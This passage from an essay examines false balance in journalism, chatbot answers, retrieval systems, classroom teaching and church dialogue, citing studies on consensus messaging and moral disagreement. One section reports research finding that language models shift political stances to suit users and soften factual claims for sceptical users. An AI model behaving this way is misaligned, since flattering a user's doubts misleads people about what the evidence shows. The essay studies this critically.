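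Imundo and Rapp (2021) got a more encouraging result in three experiments on climate change. Contrarian claims lowered people's estimates of expert agreement, even when they appeared alongside the mainstream view and whether or not the contrarian had relevant expertise. But participants who then read a weight-of-evidence statement showed no such drop, and some of their beliefs moved closer to the science. In Northwestern University's *False balance in news coverage of climate change*, Rapp suggests that two-sided coverage can make readers doubt that there is a consensus, leave them confused about what is true, or let them choose whichever view is less worrying.

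A statement can have an effect without being the main subject of a text. In *Using a News Article to Convey Climate Science Consensus Information*, Rode, Iqbal and colleagues (2021) gave two groups of Americans a news story about climate change raising the price of beer. One group's version had two extra sentences about the scientific consensus just before the final paragraph. A third group read only the statement that 97% of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused climate change is happening, and a control group answered the questions before reading anything. All 1,048 participants estimated the percentage of climate scientists who agree that humans are causing global warming.

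| What participants had read | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 80.9 |
| Article without the two sentences | 80.9 |
| Article with the two sentences | 84.6 |
| The 97% statement alone | 86.1 |

The difference between the last two groups could easily be chance, so placing the information near the end of an article did little or no harm. But both groups' estimates remained well short of 97. People who had just read that number still gave 86 on average, which closes only about a third of the gap between the control group's estimate and 97. Rode and colleagues also kept the article on screen for at least a minute, whereas someone skimming a chatbot's answer might never reach its second-to-last paragraph.

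The two sentences had no detectable effect on belief in climate change, on how much harm people expected from it, or on support for action. This is less of a problem for a neutral report than for someone trying to win support for climate policy, because the report aims to tell readers what experts think and leave them free to disagree. The effect was also about the same for liberals and conservatives.

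When Rode and colleagues asked whether "a vast majority" of scientists agree, instead of asking for a percentage, they found no effect, possibly because people had different ideas of what a vast majority is. They cite earlier work in which the figure of 97% was more effective than mentioning a majority without a number. Stock phrases don't seem to help either. In one experiment in *Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement*, putting "based on the evidence" in front of half the statements changed neither perceived agreement nor credibility. A model should therefore give a number and its source where it can, rather than write "most experts believe".

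### Five against one

A producer can also show the weight of opinion by inviting more guests from the better-supported side. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch tested this in three preregistered experiments with 887 people, nearly all German university students (*Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, 2020). Participants read about an invented disease and its vaccine, then watched a mock television discussion in which a vaccine denier attacked the vaccine's safety and the health authorities. The panel had either three guests on each side or five advocates of vaccination and one denier. Only one guest per side spoke in the first two experiments, and all the guests spoke in the third.

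The five-to-one panel did not protect viewers' attitudes or their intention to get vaccinated. The first experiment, with 101 students, hinted that it might when an advocate answered the denier, but the two larger experiments did not confirm this. Viewers had noticed the imbalance, since at least 80% recalled the exact number of guests on each side.

A short explanation of false balance before the discussion reduced the damage on all three measures (attitudes, intention and confidence in the vaccine) in the second experiment, and on intention and confidence in the third. It described the problem in general terms, without telling viewers whether the coming programme suffered from it. The effects were small, accounting for roughly 2% to 4% of the variation that other factors left unexplained, compared with 6% to 15% for an advocate's rebuttal in the same two experiments. The researchers had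 preregistered their prediction about the explanation only for the third experiment.

Koehler had suggested that showing comments in proportion to expert opinion should help if people were dividing the question into two equal camps. The panel of five guests against one was close to a test of this, and it did not work. He had also suggested that pointing out how a journalist had chosen the comments should help if people were misreading a staged conflict. The warning, which was close to a test of that idea, did work. But Schmid and colleagues asked viewers about the vaccine, not the experts, so viewers may have learned from the panel that most experts favoured vaccination and still have come away worried.

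For a model, the nearest equivalent to the five-to-one panel is OpenAI's instruction to give views attention in proportion to their acceptance and support. A reader may not learn much about expert opinion from five sentences on the mainstream view and one on the fringe. Stating the proportion in one sentence is shorter and clearer. A general warning about false balance would be riskier in a chatbot, which also answers many questions on which experts are divided. The warning might lead readers to dismiss a genuine minority view, a risk the experiments did not test.

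### Is stating the weight enough?

Koehler found that comments from each side still distorted people's judgement when they knew exactly how many experts held each view. Imundo and Rapp found that a statement about the consensus removed the distortion. Reading order doesn't seem to explain the difference. Imundo and Rapp's participants read the statement last, but Koehler showed some people the table of expert counts before the comments and others after, and found no detectable difference in how much agreement they perceived among the experts.

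A better explanation is that the two studies compared different things. Koehler's control group saw the count without the comments, so he measured how much the comments lowered perceived consensus among people who already had the count. Imundo and Rapp tested whether a statement could repair the damage in people who had been underestimating the consensus. Most people do underestimate it. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* reports that in several studies the public's average estimate of agreement among climate scientists was between 57% and 67%, when the true figure is about 97%.

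Both findings can hold for the same reader. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks 65% of experts accept a claim. A two-sided article lowers the estimate to 55%, and a weight-of-evidence statement then raises it to 80%. The statement has undone the harm, since the estimate is now above the original 65%. But if the statement alone would have raised it to 88%, the two-sided article still lowered the final estimate by eight percentage points.

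The studies also covered different topics. Participants knew almost nothing about Koehler's unnamed films and probably had no firm views on taxi fares, so the comments may have influenced them more. Many of Imundo and Rapp's participants had probably heard of the climate consensus before, and a reminder could help them recall it.

A model that must mention a fringe view should therefore state how much support the view has, which should correct most, but not all, of the false impression of balance. It should also consider whether the view needs a quotation or an argument of its own. The model can report the dissent without presenting the question as a debate by writing, for example, "About 2% of the panel disagreed."

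### Do models fall into false balance?

Models might be especially prone to false balance because they tend to accommodate their users. In earlier experiments, they shifted their stance on political topics to suit the user's stated ideology. Someone who doubts that vaccines are safe could get an answer that treats their safety as an open question.

Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for this in 135,000 answers from three small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. The questions were about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. Some asked about an established fact, and others presented a common myth as the user's own opinion. Cheon kept each question the same while varying the user's attitude from neutral through concerned to strongly sceptical.

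A grading model scored every model's answers near zero for false balance, however sceptical the user was. On climate change, Llama's rate of phrases asserting the consensus rose from 0.066 with neutral users to 0.185 with strongly sceptical ones, and a separate judge rated its answers to the strongly sceptical users firmer in 63.6% of pairs. Qwen also asserted the consensus more often, though in a softer tone, while Mistral's answers hardly changed.

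Cheon then tested whether the models' internal activations reflected the user's doubt. A simple classifier could use them to tell neutral prompts from sceptical ones perfectly in Llama and Qwen, but only 72% of the time in Mistral. Mistral may have held its position mainly because it barely detected the doubt. But when a simulated user stayed sceptical for five turns, Mistral asserted the consensus more.

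Llama, however, rebutted vaccine myths slightly less firmly when the user was sceptical. As the user grew more sceptical about climate change over five turns, Llama stated basic facts less firmly but corrected myths more firmly, and Qwen became less assertive overall. Less firm answers are less clear rather than falsely balanced, but a reader might not notice the difference. Much of the evidence also comes from counting phrases, which could miss a model asserting a consensus and then undercutting it in the next paragraph. Current models are far larger than these three and may behave differently.

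An audit of health answers found a higher rate of problems. In February 2025, researchers led by Nicholas Tiller put 50 questions on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance to five popular chatbots. According to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026), two experts judged 49.6% of the 250 answers problematic, including 19.6% that were highly problematic. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* adds that the scoring focused particularly on false balance between scientific and unscientific claims. But it also covered accuracy and completeness, so the totals don't show how often false balance was the problem. The questions were designed to push the chatbots towards misinformation, and the chatbots' makers have since replaced the models tested. Open-ended questions produced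 40 of the roughly 49 highly problematic answers. This is a bad sign for questions about what each side says, which are also open-ended.

### When a system searches before it answers

Many chatbots search for documents and write their answers from what they find, so the mix of documents can tilt the answer. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, added accurate but one-sided documents to a collection that a model searched. They then asked it 210 questions on 42 controversial topics and scored each answer +1 if it took the "pro" side, −1 if it took the "con" side and 0 if it was neutral. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged +0.04 with the original collection. When the added documents made up about 19% of the debate documents on a topic, the average moved to +0.37 or −0.33, depending on which side they favoured. Models from four other companies moved in the same directions. Fact-checking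 would not have caught this, because the added documents were accurate and had been selected for the side they took.

As a remedy, the researchers used a small classifier to label the search results and gave the model a fixed quota of two documents for, two against and one neutral. Combined with an instruction to weigh both sides' strongest evidence equally, the quota brought the averages to within 0.03 of zero, while the instruction alone left them at +0.26 and −0.29. With the original collection, the full method also raised a grading model's score for coverage of the arguments from 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5.

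Yang, Dong and colleagues tested this only on questions that have no widely accepted answer. On a settled question, the same quota would produce the false balance that Koehler studied. Asked whether vaccines cause autism, the system would search as far as the fiftieth result, if necessary, for two documents claiming that they do, and pass them on with two showing that they don't. Under its instructions, the model should reflect a disagreement only if the question is "genuinely contested", so a capable model might still answer correctly. But the scoring would penalize that answer, giving a clear "no" −1 and an evasive answer a perfect 0.

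A system that uses quotas to include documents from each side first has to decide whether experts agree, and it needs evidence for that decision other than the number of pages on each side. A question about assisted dying may need a quota for one part and not for another. The record shows that Canada removed the requirement that death be reasonably foreseeable, so the system needs no documents denying it, but it does need documents from both sides on whether Parliament was right to remove it.

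### What readers believe afterwards

All these tests examine the models' answers, but nobody seems to have published an experiment in which people read a chatbot's "both sides" answer and then estimate how much experts agree.

*News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust* (Dolan, 2026) describes research led by Shreya Dubey at the University of Amsterdam. Her team built a chatbot that offered summaries of eight articles on climate change, four mainstream and four that opposed climate action or called climate change a hoax. In two studies, with 177 and 58 participants, people with strong conspiracy beliefs trusted the chatbot more than other participants did and were more eager to use such a tool again. In the first study, they also spent less time reading the mainstream summaries than the alternative ones. Dubey warned that the balance that made the chatbot appealing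 could also make misinformation seem legitimate.

Training a model on users' ratings may teach it false balance if some users reward answers that give fringe claims equal space. A model that seems partisan will also be less able to convey where experts stand to users who distrust it. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 people talked with ChatGPT about economic questions on which they disagreed with most economists. Warning them that the chatbot was biased against their party reduced its persuasive effect by 28%.

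Other studies suggest that the slant of a model's text does influence readers. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports an experiment in which factually accurate summaries of historical events shifted readers' opinions. In UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, models changed the sentiment of product reviews in 26.5% of their summaries, and people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a summary than after reading the original review. Neither study was about experts, but both make it likely that people draw conclusions when a model writes "some scientists say".

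### Measuring the reader's estimate

An evaluator can run the missing experiment by having people read the model's answer and then asking a question like the one Rode and colleagues used, about what percentage of the relevant experts accept a particular claim. The error is the average absolute difference between each reader's estimate and the true percentage, taken from a survey of experts. One comparison group reads nothing, which shows what people already believed, and another reads only the survey result, which shows how well people do when told directly. The answer passes if its readers' error is clearly smaller than the first group's and no more than a chosen margin above the second's. If estimates vary as much as those in the beer-price study, about 220 readers per group would be enough to measure the difference between two groups' average estimates to within three points either way.

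The test must include claims on which experts are divided. If experts mostly agreed on every claim, as they do on the carbon tax, a model could do well by ending every answer with "experts overwhelmingly agree". Suppose readers of its answers put agreement at 90% on the carbon tax and 80% on the minimum wage. The first estimate is close to the panel's 93%, but the second is more than twice the real 38%. Evaluators should also compare the gap between the two estimates, here 10 points, with the real gap of 55 points.

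They should also ask about readers' general impression of agreement, which Koehler's comments distorted most. A reader might repeat "93%" correctly and still feel that economists are deeply divided over the carbon tax.

The choice of relevant experts can change *T*. For example, palliative-care doctors and statisticians who study prognosis might give different answers about how often doctors misjudge a patient's life expectancy. Evaluators should fix the group before they see any results and name it in the question.

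Experts may never have been surveyed on many claims in the assisted-dying debate, such as the claim that legalisation itself tends to widen eligibility. In these cases, a model should describe the evidence and explain why it is thin, without inventing a percentage. The evaluator should let readers answer "there is too little evidence to say" and count how many do.

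## Whether questions of value can be falsely balanced

A survey of economists can show that a writer has made a carbon tax look more disputed than it is, but no survey can show in the same way that a writer has been too generous to the view that intentional killing is always wrong. People still accuse reporters of false balance on moral grounds. The Sun Journal column *Five minutes for Hitler, five minutes for the Jews* recalls an editor's retort to a reporter straining to balance a story in which one side clearly had the stronger moral position. Such an accusation makes sense only if one moral view can be better supported than another, and many people doubt that.

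### The argument that they cannot

The doubt can be set out as a short argument:

1. Balance is false only if there is a fact about which view is better supported.
2. On a pure question of value there is no such fact, or none that anyone can show.
3. So a report that treats the opposing views equally misleads nobody.

The opening premise fits the usual definition of false balance, which refers to evidence. *Post-Truth, False Balance and Virtuous Gatekeeping* describes three kinds. A reporter may give an outlying scientist as much attention as the consensus, treat an actor's views on vaccines as equal to a vaccine researcher's, or counter a climate report by noting that last winter was cold. In each case, the reporter has ignored a scientific standard.

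But a writer can also misstate how many people hold a view, whatever its merits. "Americans are divided over slavery" would be false even if no moral view were better supported than any other. Whether a film is good is a question of value, yet in Koehler's study of film reviews, opposing extracts led readers to underestimate how much the critics agreed.

The claim that there is no fact about which moral view is better supported usually rests on rejecting moral realism, the theory that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. When David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed about 1,800 English-speaking philosophers in 2020, 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26% rejected it or leaned towards rejecting it. A reporter who treats all moral views equally because "there are no moral facts" is therefore taking the less popular side of a dispute among philosophers. Realism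 doesn't help the reporter much either, because a moral fact that nobody can establish is no reason to give one view more space.

One moral view can be shown to be better supported than another, if showing means giving reasons to which the other side has no good reply. Critics of slavery have shown in this sense that it is wrong. Requiring that everyone be convinced would be too strict, because by that standard nobody has shown that the Earth is round.

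A critic can also fault a moral view without assuming realism. Someone may believe that it is wrong to make a dog suffer for fun, because dogs feel pain, but that the pain of pigs does not matter at all. Unless they can point to a relevant difference between dogs and pigs, these beliefs are inconsistent and they have to revise at least one. They could revise either, so a report can point out the inconsistency without declaring the other side right.

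Other moral views depend on false claims of fact. In 1851 the Louisiana physician Samuel Cartwright claimed that enslaved people who ran away had a disease he called drapetomania. Defenders of slavery used claims like this to argue that slavery suited enslaved people. A report that presented Cartwright's diagnosis alongside the testimony of people who had escaped and left readers to choose between them would be falsely balanced in the ordinary sense.

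The argument is stronger when the parties accept the same facts and disagree only about how much each consideration matters. *A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of whether a company should put profit or its employees' well-being first. Its model scores each option as a weighted sum of financial return, employee welfare and long-term sustainability. The question does not fix the weights, so any single answer brings in a moral framework the user did not supply.

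One of the options in that example is a "balanced approach", which ranks first if sustainability has enough weight. A model that recommends a compromise is therefore also applying a set of weights. Journalists have the same habit, according to a media textbook from Macmillan. They often take a position midway between two sides and present it as detachment.

Equal treatment can also mislead people. Prospect's *What teaching philosophy taught me about BBC balance* cites Bernard Williams's remark that moral philosophy always risks misleading people about important matters. The choice of which views to discuss can mislead them. The philosopher Neil Levy argues that giving someone a platform is itself evidence that their view deserves to be taken seriously, and Xin (2026) applies his argument to university speakers in *not up for debate?*. An answer that gave two respectful paragraphs to slavery's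 defenders and two to abolitionists would wrongly suggest that informed people are still weighing the question.

The argument therefore justifies equal treatment only when each view is consistent, has serious defenders and does not rely on false factual claims. Many moral disputes meet these conditions only in part, so someone has to judge which parts meet them.

### Tests from the classroom

Teachers have argued about that decision for decades. They call teaching *directive* when the teacher means to persuade pupils that a claim is true or false, and *non-directive* when the teacher wants pupils to understand the positions and reach their own conclusions. They disagree about which questions should be taught each way.

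The behavioural test treats a question as open whenever a good number of people disagree about it. *Criteria for Controversy* (Anders and Shudak, 2016) recounts two objections that the philosopher Robert Dearden raised in 1981. The test would count a question as open when children argue about a capital city, even though any atlas would settle it. And a teacher who treated every dispute as open would encourage pupils to think that truth is whatever a group believes. The philosopher of education Michael Hand added in 2008 that the test would miss questions that have no settled answer but are too remote from people's concerns for anyone to argue about.

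Dearden and Hand preferred an epistemic test. A question is open when, in Dearden's words, "contrary views can be held without those views being contrary to reason". Hand argued that schools exist to make pupils more rational, and that if a teacher stays neutral on a question the evidence settles, pupils will conclude that people should believe things because others agree, not because of the evidence. He applied the test to morality as well as science. In 2007 he used it to argue that schools should teach that there is nothing morally wrong with homosexual acts, because the arguments that they are wrong fail.

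Tillson (2017), in *When to teach for belief*, accepts a version of the test but rejects Hand's reasons for it. A mathematics teacher who sets a problem and withholds the answer does not lead pupils to think that there is no answer. Teachers could also persuade pupils of a disputed claim without indoctrinating them, for example by giving good reasons for a religious belief that other people reasonably reject. Tillson instead bases the test on what is at stake, arguing that teachers should teach known truths as true when ignorance of them could do serious harm. Doctors, for example, would be doing wrong if they alone knew that smoking causes cancer and never mentioned it unless a patient asked. In *Revisited* (2026), Hand reviews the objections to the test and still defends it.

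The epistemic test is hard to apply to moral questions because people disagree about its result. Xin points out that two people can give the same answer to a question and still disagree about whether it is settled. The education scholar Diana Hess calls questions that move between open and closed "tipping" issues, and Xin counts the moral status of abortion among them. People who think such a question is closed see debating it as much like debating slavery, while people who think it is open see refusing to debate it as closed-minded.

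A political test is meant to avoid this. Under it, teachers may teach an answer as settled if the public values of a liberal democracy, such as the equal standing of citizens, already imply it. Otherwise, they should stay neutral. Hand objected that the line between public and private values exists to limit what the state may force people to do, whereas a teacher gives advice. He also thought it hard to justify promoting whatever moral outlook a society happens to favour. Anders and Shudak use divorce to show how much the test's results can change over time. On their account, divorce was once wrong by public values, then open to dispute, and is now permissible.

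In their 2015 book *The Political Classroom*, Hess and Paula McAvoy classify questions in two ways. Hess explained to Kappan, an American education magazine, that they separate empirical questions from policy questions, which ask what to do. They call a question of either kind settled if there is broad agreement that a particular answer is well warranted, and open if it is a matter of live controversy. Whether humans are changing the climate is a settled empirical question, while what to do about it is an open policy question. To judge whether a political question is live, they look for it on ballots, in courts and legislatures, and in party platforms.

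Their test is easy to apply, but a well-funded movement could reopen a settled question by getting it onto a ballot. Anders and Shudak would instead ask whether the authoritative experts in the relevant fields disagree. That works for climate science, but applying it to abortion would require agreement on whether the relevant experts are philosophers, theologians, doctors or lawyers.

A teacher planning a lesson usually has to decide only whether to teach an issue directively or non-directively. A model reporting a dispute has to decide both whether to mention a view and whether to present it as well supported. The behavioural test is good enough for the first decision, because a user who asks what people think should hear what they do think. It doesn't help with the second, which needs something closer to the epistemic test. For example, a model can report that some people believe vaccines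 cause autism and also say that they are wrong.

### Reasonable people who disagree

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls listed reasons why moral disagreement can persist among people who reason well, which he called the burdens of judgement. Evidence can be complex and conflicting. People who agree on which considerations matter may weigh them differently. Concepts are vague in hard cases, and people's life experience affects how they apply them. Free institutions will therefore always produce a variety of religious and moral outlooks, and Rawls thought it unreasonable to use state power to impose one of them on everyone.

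Rawls used "reasonable" mainly to describe how people treat each other. Reasonable people offer fair terms of cooperation, keep to them if others do, and accept the burdens of judgement (the reasons why conscientious people can still disagree). Someone can be reasonable in this sense and hold a false belief. So "reasonable people disagree about abortion" does not imply that each side has equally good arguments. That claim is much harder to establish, and a model that makes it should state it explicitly.

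Rawls considered some moral questions settled. He called the rejection of slavery a "provisional fixed point", a conviction that any acceptable theory of justice has to accommodate. He had more difficulty with abortion. A footnote in *Political Liberalism* (1993) stated that any reasonable balance of three political values (respect for human life, the reproduction of society over time, and women's equality) would give women a right to abortion in the first three months. Rawls later explained that this was his opinion, not an argument.

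Some of Rawls's followers would limit what public schools teach to what politically reasonable citizens could accept. In *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling*, Tillson (2023) replies that this rule either has absurd consequences or undermines itself when its defenders try to avoid them. A developer who applied the rule to a model would face a related problem, because they would have to choose which citizens count as reasonable, and their definition could exclude opponents of abortion.

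### Broadcasters and Wikipedia

British broadcasters must show "due impartiality" on political and industrial controversies and on current public policy. Ofcom, the regulator, explains that "due" means appropriate to the subject and the programme, and that broadcasters need not give every view equal time. This leaves most decisions about balance to editors. A moral question unconnected to policy, such as whether to eat meat, can fall outside these rules.

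The BBC Trust's 2007 report *From Seesaw to Wagon Wheel* argued that most debates in modern Britain had many more than two sides. The seesaw stood for the old practice of balancing two parties, or a union and an employer. The wagon wheel was the television chart of where a cricketer has hit the ball, with lines of different lengths running in all directions from a centre that can move. Coverage of assisted dying that would have featured only a campaigner and a bishop under the old practice could also include a disability-rights campaigner and a Christian who supports the law.

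The BBC also applies a version of the political test. Under its editorial guidelines, due impartiality does not require detachment from basic democratic principles such as the right to vote and the rule of law. In 2019 its complaints unit partly upheld a complaint against the presenter Naga Munchetty, who had criticised Donald Trump for telling four congresswomen to go back to the countries they came from. The director-general, Tony Hall, overturned the ruling and told staff that the BBC was not impartial about racism. The people involved at the BBC all agreed that racism was wrong, but disagreed about how far a presenter could go in applying that judgement to a named politician.

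American journalists make similar distinctions without a regulator. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists (SEJ), few television presenters hesitate to condemn sex crimes against children, newspapers condemn officials who take bribes, and nobody expects either to present the opposing view.

Complaints from both sides don't show that an editor has drawn the line in the right place. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) cites a 2018 British poll in which 22% of respondents thought the BBC leaned left and 18% thought it leaned right. Among left-wing respondents, 41% saw a right-wing bias and 9% a left-wing one, while among right-wing respondents, 50% saw a left-wing bias and 14% a right-wing one. If critics judged a broadcaster by how far it was from their own views, even a badly slanted one might get complaints from both sides.

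Wikipedia's neutrality policy is more definite, requiring articles to represent the significant views published in reliable sources in proportion to their prominence in those sources. A view's popularity with the public or with Wikipedia's editors does not count. This works well when reliable sources are mostly scholarly and scholars rely on evidence. On a moral question, coverage depends on who publishes, so a view that bioethicists often defend in journals will get more space than one that many churchgoers hold and few academics write about.

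Readers may apply the same written rule differently. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) turned Wikipedia's policy into an eight-point definition of neutrality. They asked four language models to use it to rate 1,394 pairs of articles about politicians from Wikipedia and Grokipedia, its AI-written rival. DeepSeek rated 86.9% of the articles neutral, while Claude rated only 25% neutral. When Vlahos and colleagues repeated the ratings on a sample without the definition, about 86% of the labels stayed the same. They took this as reassurance that the definition had not favoured Wikipedia, but it also suggests that the models were mostly applying their own standards.

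### What could serve as a weight

The philosopher Mikkel Gerken has proposed a rule for science journalism that resolves the conflict between the ideals of balance (favouring no hypothesis) and reliability (reporting only the best-supported ones). Reporters may include opposing hypotheses but should make clear what kind of scientific justification each one has and how strong it is. A reporter might explain that one claim rests on large studies in several countries and another on twelve selected patients. Gerken prefers this to reporting only that scientists agree, because it also tells readers why.

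The rule does not rank two views when science supports neither. OpenAI's instruction to allocate attention by "acceptance and evidential support" has the same gap on moral questions, and there are three obvious ways to fill it.

Public opinion is easy to measure, but it changes. In 1958, 4% of Americans told Gallup they approved of marriage between Black and white people. By 2021, 94% did. In 1958, a model that allocated space by popularity would have given the case for such marriages about one sentence in 25. Opinion also varies by country. Menzner and Leidner observe that universal health care is a left-wing cause in the United States, while mainstream conservative parties in many European countries support it. A poll is good evidence of what a population thinks, and a model should present it that way.

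Surveys of philosophers record the views of people who have studied the arguments. In Bourget and Chalmers's survey, 82% thought abortion permissible in the first three months of an ordinary pregnancy and 13% thought it impermissible. But people choose their specialism partly because of what they already believe. In the 2009 edition, 72% of specialists in the philosophy of religion leaned towards belief in God, compared with 15% of philosophers overall. Training may not protect philosophers from ordinary errors either. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order in which moral dilemmas appeared influenced professional philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's. *Post-Truth, False Balance and Virtuous Gatekeeping* adds that presenting a question of value as one for experts alone may be a "false imbalance".

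Quality of argument is closest to what people want a weight to measure. An evaluator can check, without taking sides, whether the conclusion follows, whether the factual premises are true, and whether the argument answers well-known objections. But the evaluator must also judge the moral premises, which are what the parties to a deep disagreement dispute. Someone who thinks that human life is sacred will rate an argument from that premise highly, while someone who does not will find the argument unsupported. Using a language model as the evaluator would not help if models disagree about arguments as much as they did about encyclopaedia articles.

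### Slavery, abortion, meat and a carbon tax

The tests give clear answers for slavery and much less clear ones for the other three.

| Question | Do many people disagree? | Can people reasonably hold contrary views? | Do democratic values settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should slavery be legal? | No | No | Yes, against it |
| Is abortion wrong? | Yes | Disputed, though many writers on teaching think so | Each side claims that they do |
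| Is it wrong to eat meat? | Yes, though few people avoid it | Yes | No |
| Should a country adopt a carbon tax? | Yes | Yes, on whether to adopt it | No |

A model should say plainly that slavery is wrong. It should also be able to explain fairly why people once defended it, since a student of the American South needs to know what those people believed. Related questions can still be open, such as whether prisoners may be forced to work. The US Constitution bans involuntary servitude except as punishment for a crime, and in 2024 Californians voted by about 53% to 47% against removing a similar exception from their state constitution. A model that treated every question that mentions slavery as settled would describe that vote poorly.

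Supporters of legal abortion argue that women cannot be equal citizens without it. Many opponents argue that equality should extend to the fetus. Applying the political test therefore requires first deciding whom equality covers, which the two sides dispute. Some of the factual claims are easier to settle. In 2003, more than a hundred experts convened by the US National Cancer Institute concluded that abortion does not raise the risk of breast cancer, so a model should not present this finding as one side's opinion.

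Polls on abortion also show that a two-sided account leaves out a large middle group. In 2024, 35% of Americans told Gallup that abortion should be legal in all circumstances, 50% only in some, and 12% in none. According to the Macmillan textbook, journalists seldom represent this middle group, although studies find that most Americans belong to it.

**Eating meat.** The possible weights conflict here. In a 2023 Gallup poll, only about 5% of Americans said they were vegetarian or vegan, but 45% of the philosophers in the 2020 survey thought it wrong to eat meat in ordinary circumstances, against 48% who thought it permissible. A model that followed public practice would treat vegetarianism as a fringe view, while one that followed philosophers would present the question as evenly divided. Democratic values offer little guidance because animals are not citizens. In 2024 a group of researchers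 declared that there was strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds, which bears on one premise of the debate but doesn't settle how much an animal's suffering should count against a person's interest in eating meat.

Koehler's economists agree almost unanimously that a carbon tax is cheaper than fuel-economy rules. That is a good reason not to present the cost comparison as an even dispute, but it does not settle which policy to choose. Suppose, with invented scores out of ten, that the tax gets 9 for cheapness and 3 for keeping petrol prices down, while the rules get 5 and 8. If a voter gives cheapness a weight of *w* and petrol prices a weight of 1 − *w*, the tax scores 3 + 6*w* and the rules score 8 − 3*w*. The tax scores higher only if *w* is above 5/9, or about 0.56. The economists' agreement supports the scores for cheapness, but the voter chooses *w*. It would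 therefore be false to write that "economists are divided", but writing that "economists overwhelmingly support the tax" would hide the voter's choice of weight.

### Marking facts, values and weights

A model should therefore keep factual and moral claims separate, and say that one view has more support only when it can name a basis for the claim. For example, it could write "Most Americans favour some limits on abortion, according to Gallup", but not "Most people accept that some limits are reasonable", because the second sentence turns a poll result into a moral endorsement.

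An evaluator can check this by marking every phrase that gives a view more or less standing, including obvious ones such as "most experts" or "a small minority" and ones that are easy to miss, such as "extreme", "mainstream", "merely" and "common-sense". The evaluator then counts how many of these phrases have a named basis that supports them. A separate list, made before anyone reads the answer, contains the claims that have good evidence, and the evaluator counts how many of those the answer weighs correctly.

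Suppose an answer about abortion contains four such phrases. It cites a Gallup poll for what Americans think and the National Cancer Institute for the finding on breast cancer. It also mentions "an argument that many philosophers reject", without naming a source, and "the extreme view that abortion is always wrong". Only the first two have a basis, so the score is 0.50. If the list has three claims that need a weight and the answer gives one for two of them, it scores 0.67 on that measure. Evaluators need both scores because an answer with no weights would pass the check on phrases without telling readers what the evidence on breast cancer shows.

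Evaluators also need to know which moral questions a model may treat as settled. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), a study of how models change positions in debate, uses a test set that separates 220 moral trade-offs, with defensible arguments for both options, from 80 clear moral norms, each intended to have one unambiguous answer. The questions were built with help from Claude Opus 5. If a developer used a list like this to train or grade another model, the first model's judgments about which moral questions are settled could carry over.

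People who disagree with each other would be a safer source for the list. A developer could recruit panels from opposing political and religious camps, have each panel separately sort the questions into open and closed, and treat a question as closed only if every panel does. The panels should easily agree to close the question of whether slavery is wrong. Abortion would stay open if even one panel thought the other side deserved a hearing, even if most members of every panel held firm views on it. The developer should publish the list with the panels' reasons, so that a user who gets a flat moral verdict can find out who considered the question closed and why.

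## How churches write joint statements about lasting disagreement

The rules that developers and the American government have written for language models cover caricature, omission and false balance, but not false agreement. Churches have worked on that problem for decades. When theologians from two churches write a joint text, they have to state what both believe without being so vague that each side can read its own doctrine into it. In *Communion in Growth* (2017), the Lutheran-Catholic Dialogue Commission for Finland quotes a warning that Catholic bishops gave at the Second Vatican Council in the 1960s against "false irenicism", a kind of peacemaking that clouds what the church teaches.

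Church negotiators have help that someone describing the assisted-dying debate lacks. Each church has fixed texts, so a drafter can check a summary against the decrees of the Council of Trent (1545–1563) or the Lutheran *Book of Concord* (1580). Those texts condemn particular teachings, which negotiators can work through one by one. Church authorities must also approve the final wording, so each side can strike out a sentence it thinks false. The fixed texts can also make agreement harder. Maffeis observes in *The Catholic and Lutheran Joint Declaration on the Doctrine of Justification* that old controversies often shaped the language in which a church states its faith. Wording faithful to one side may therefore exclude the other.

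### The dispute over justification

Justification is the Christian term for how sinful people come to be right with God. Christianity Today (1998) summarises the dispute that has divided Lutherans and Catholics since the sixteenth century. Lutherans taught that God justifies people by faith alone, and that justifying them means declaring them righteous. Catholics taught that God also makes them increasingly righteous, through gifts of grace that lead them to do good works. The Catholic account seemed to Lutherans to let people earn their salvation, while the Lutheran account seemed to Catholics to leave sinners unchanged. Each side formally condemned the other's teaching.

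In 1999 the Lutheran World Federation, an association of 124 churches, and the Catholic Church signed the *Joint Declaration on the Doctrine of Justification*, which grew out of thirty years of dialogue. According to Salt+Light Media's history of the Declaration (2024), a German working group asked in 1986 whether either church still taught what the other had condemned, and the two churches then agreed to summarise the dialogues in a text that both could formally adopt.

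### "We confess together"

The core of the Joint Declaration covers seven topics, such as sin, faith and the assurance of salvation. On each topic, a paragraph beginning "We confess together" states the shared belief. The Lutherans and the Catholics then each explain, in a paragraph or so, what they emphasise, what they mean by it and, in most cases, what they do not mean.

The churches confess together that good works follow justification as its fruits and that Christians are obliged to do them. In paragraph 38, Catholics explain why they call good works "meritorious", a word that Lutherans had long rejected. Lutherans give their own view in paragraph 39.

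| | Catholics | Lutherans |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis | Good works are "meritorious" | Good works are fruits and signs of justification, not merits |
| What they mean | The Bible promises these works a reward in heaven, and people are responsible for what they do | God's acceptance of a person is always complete, so works cannot add to it |
| What they do not mean | That good works stop being gifts of God, or that anyone earns justification | That the effects of righteousness cannot grow in a person's life, or that eternal life is in no sense a reward |

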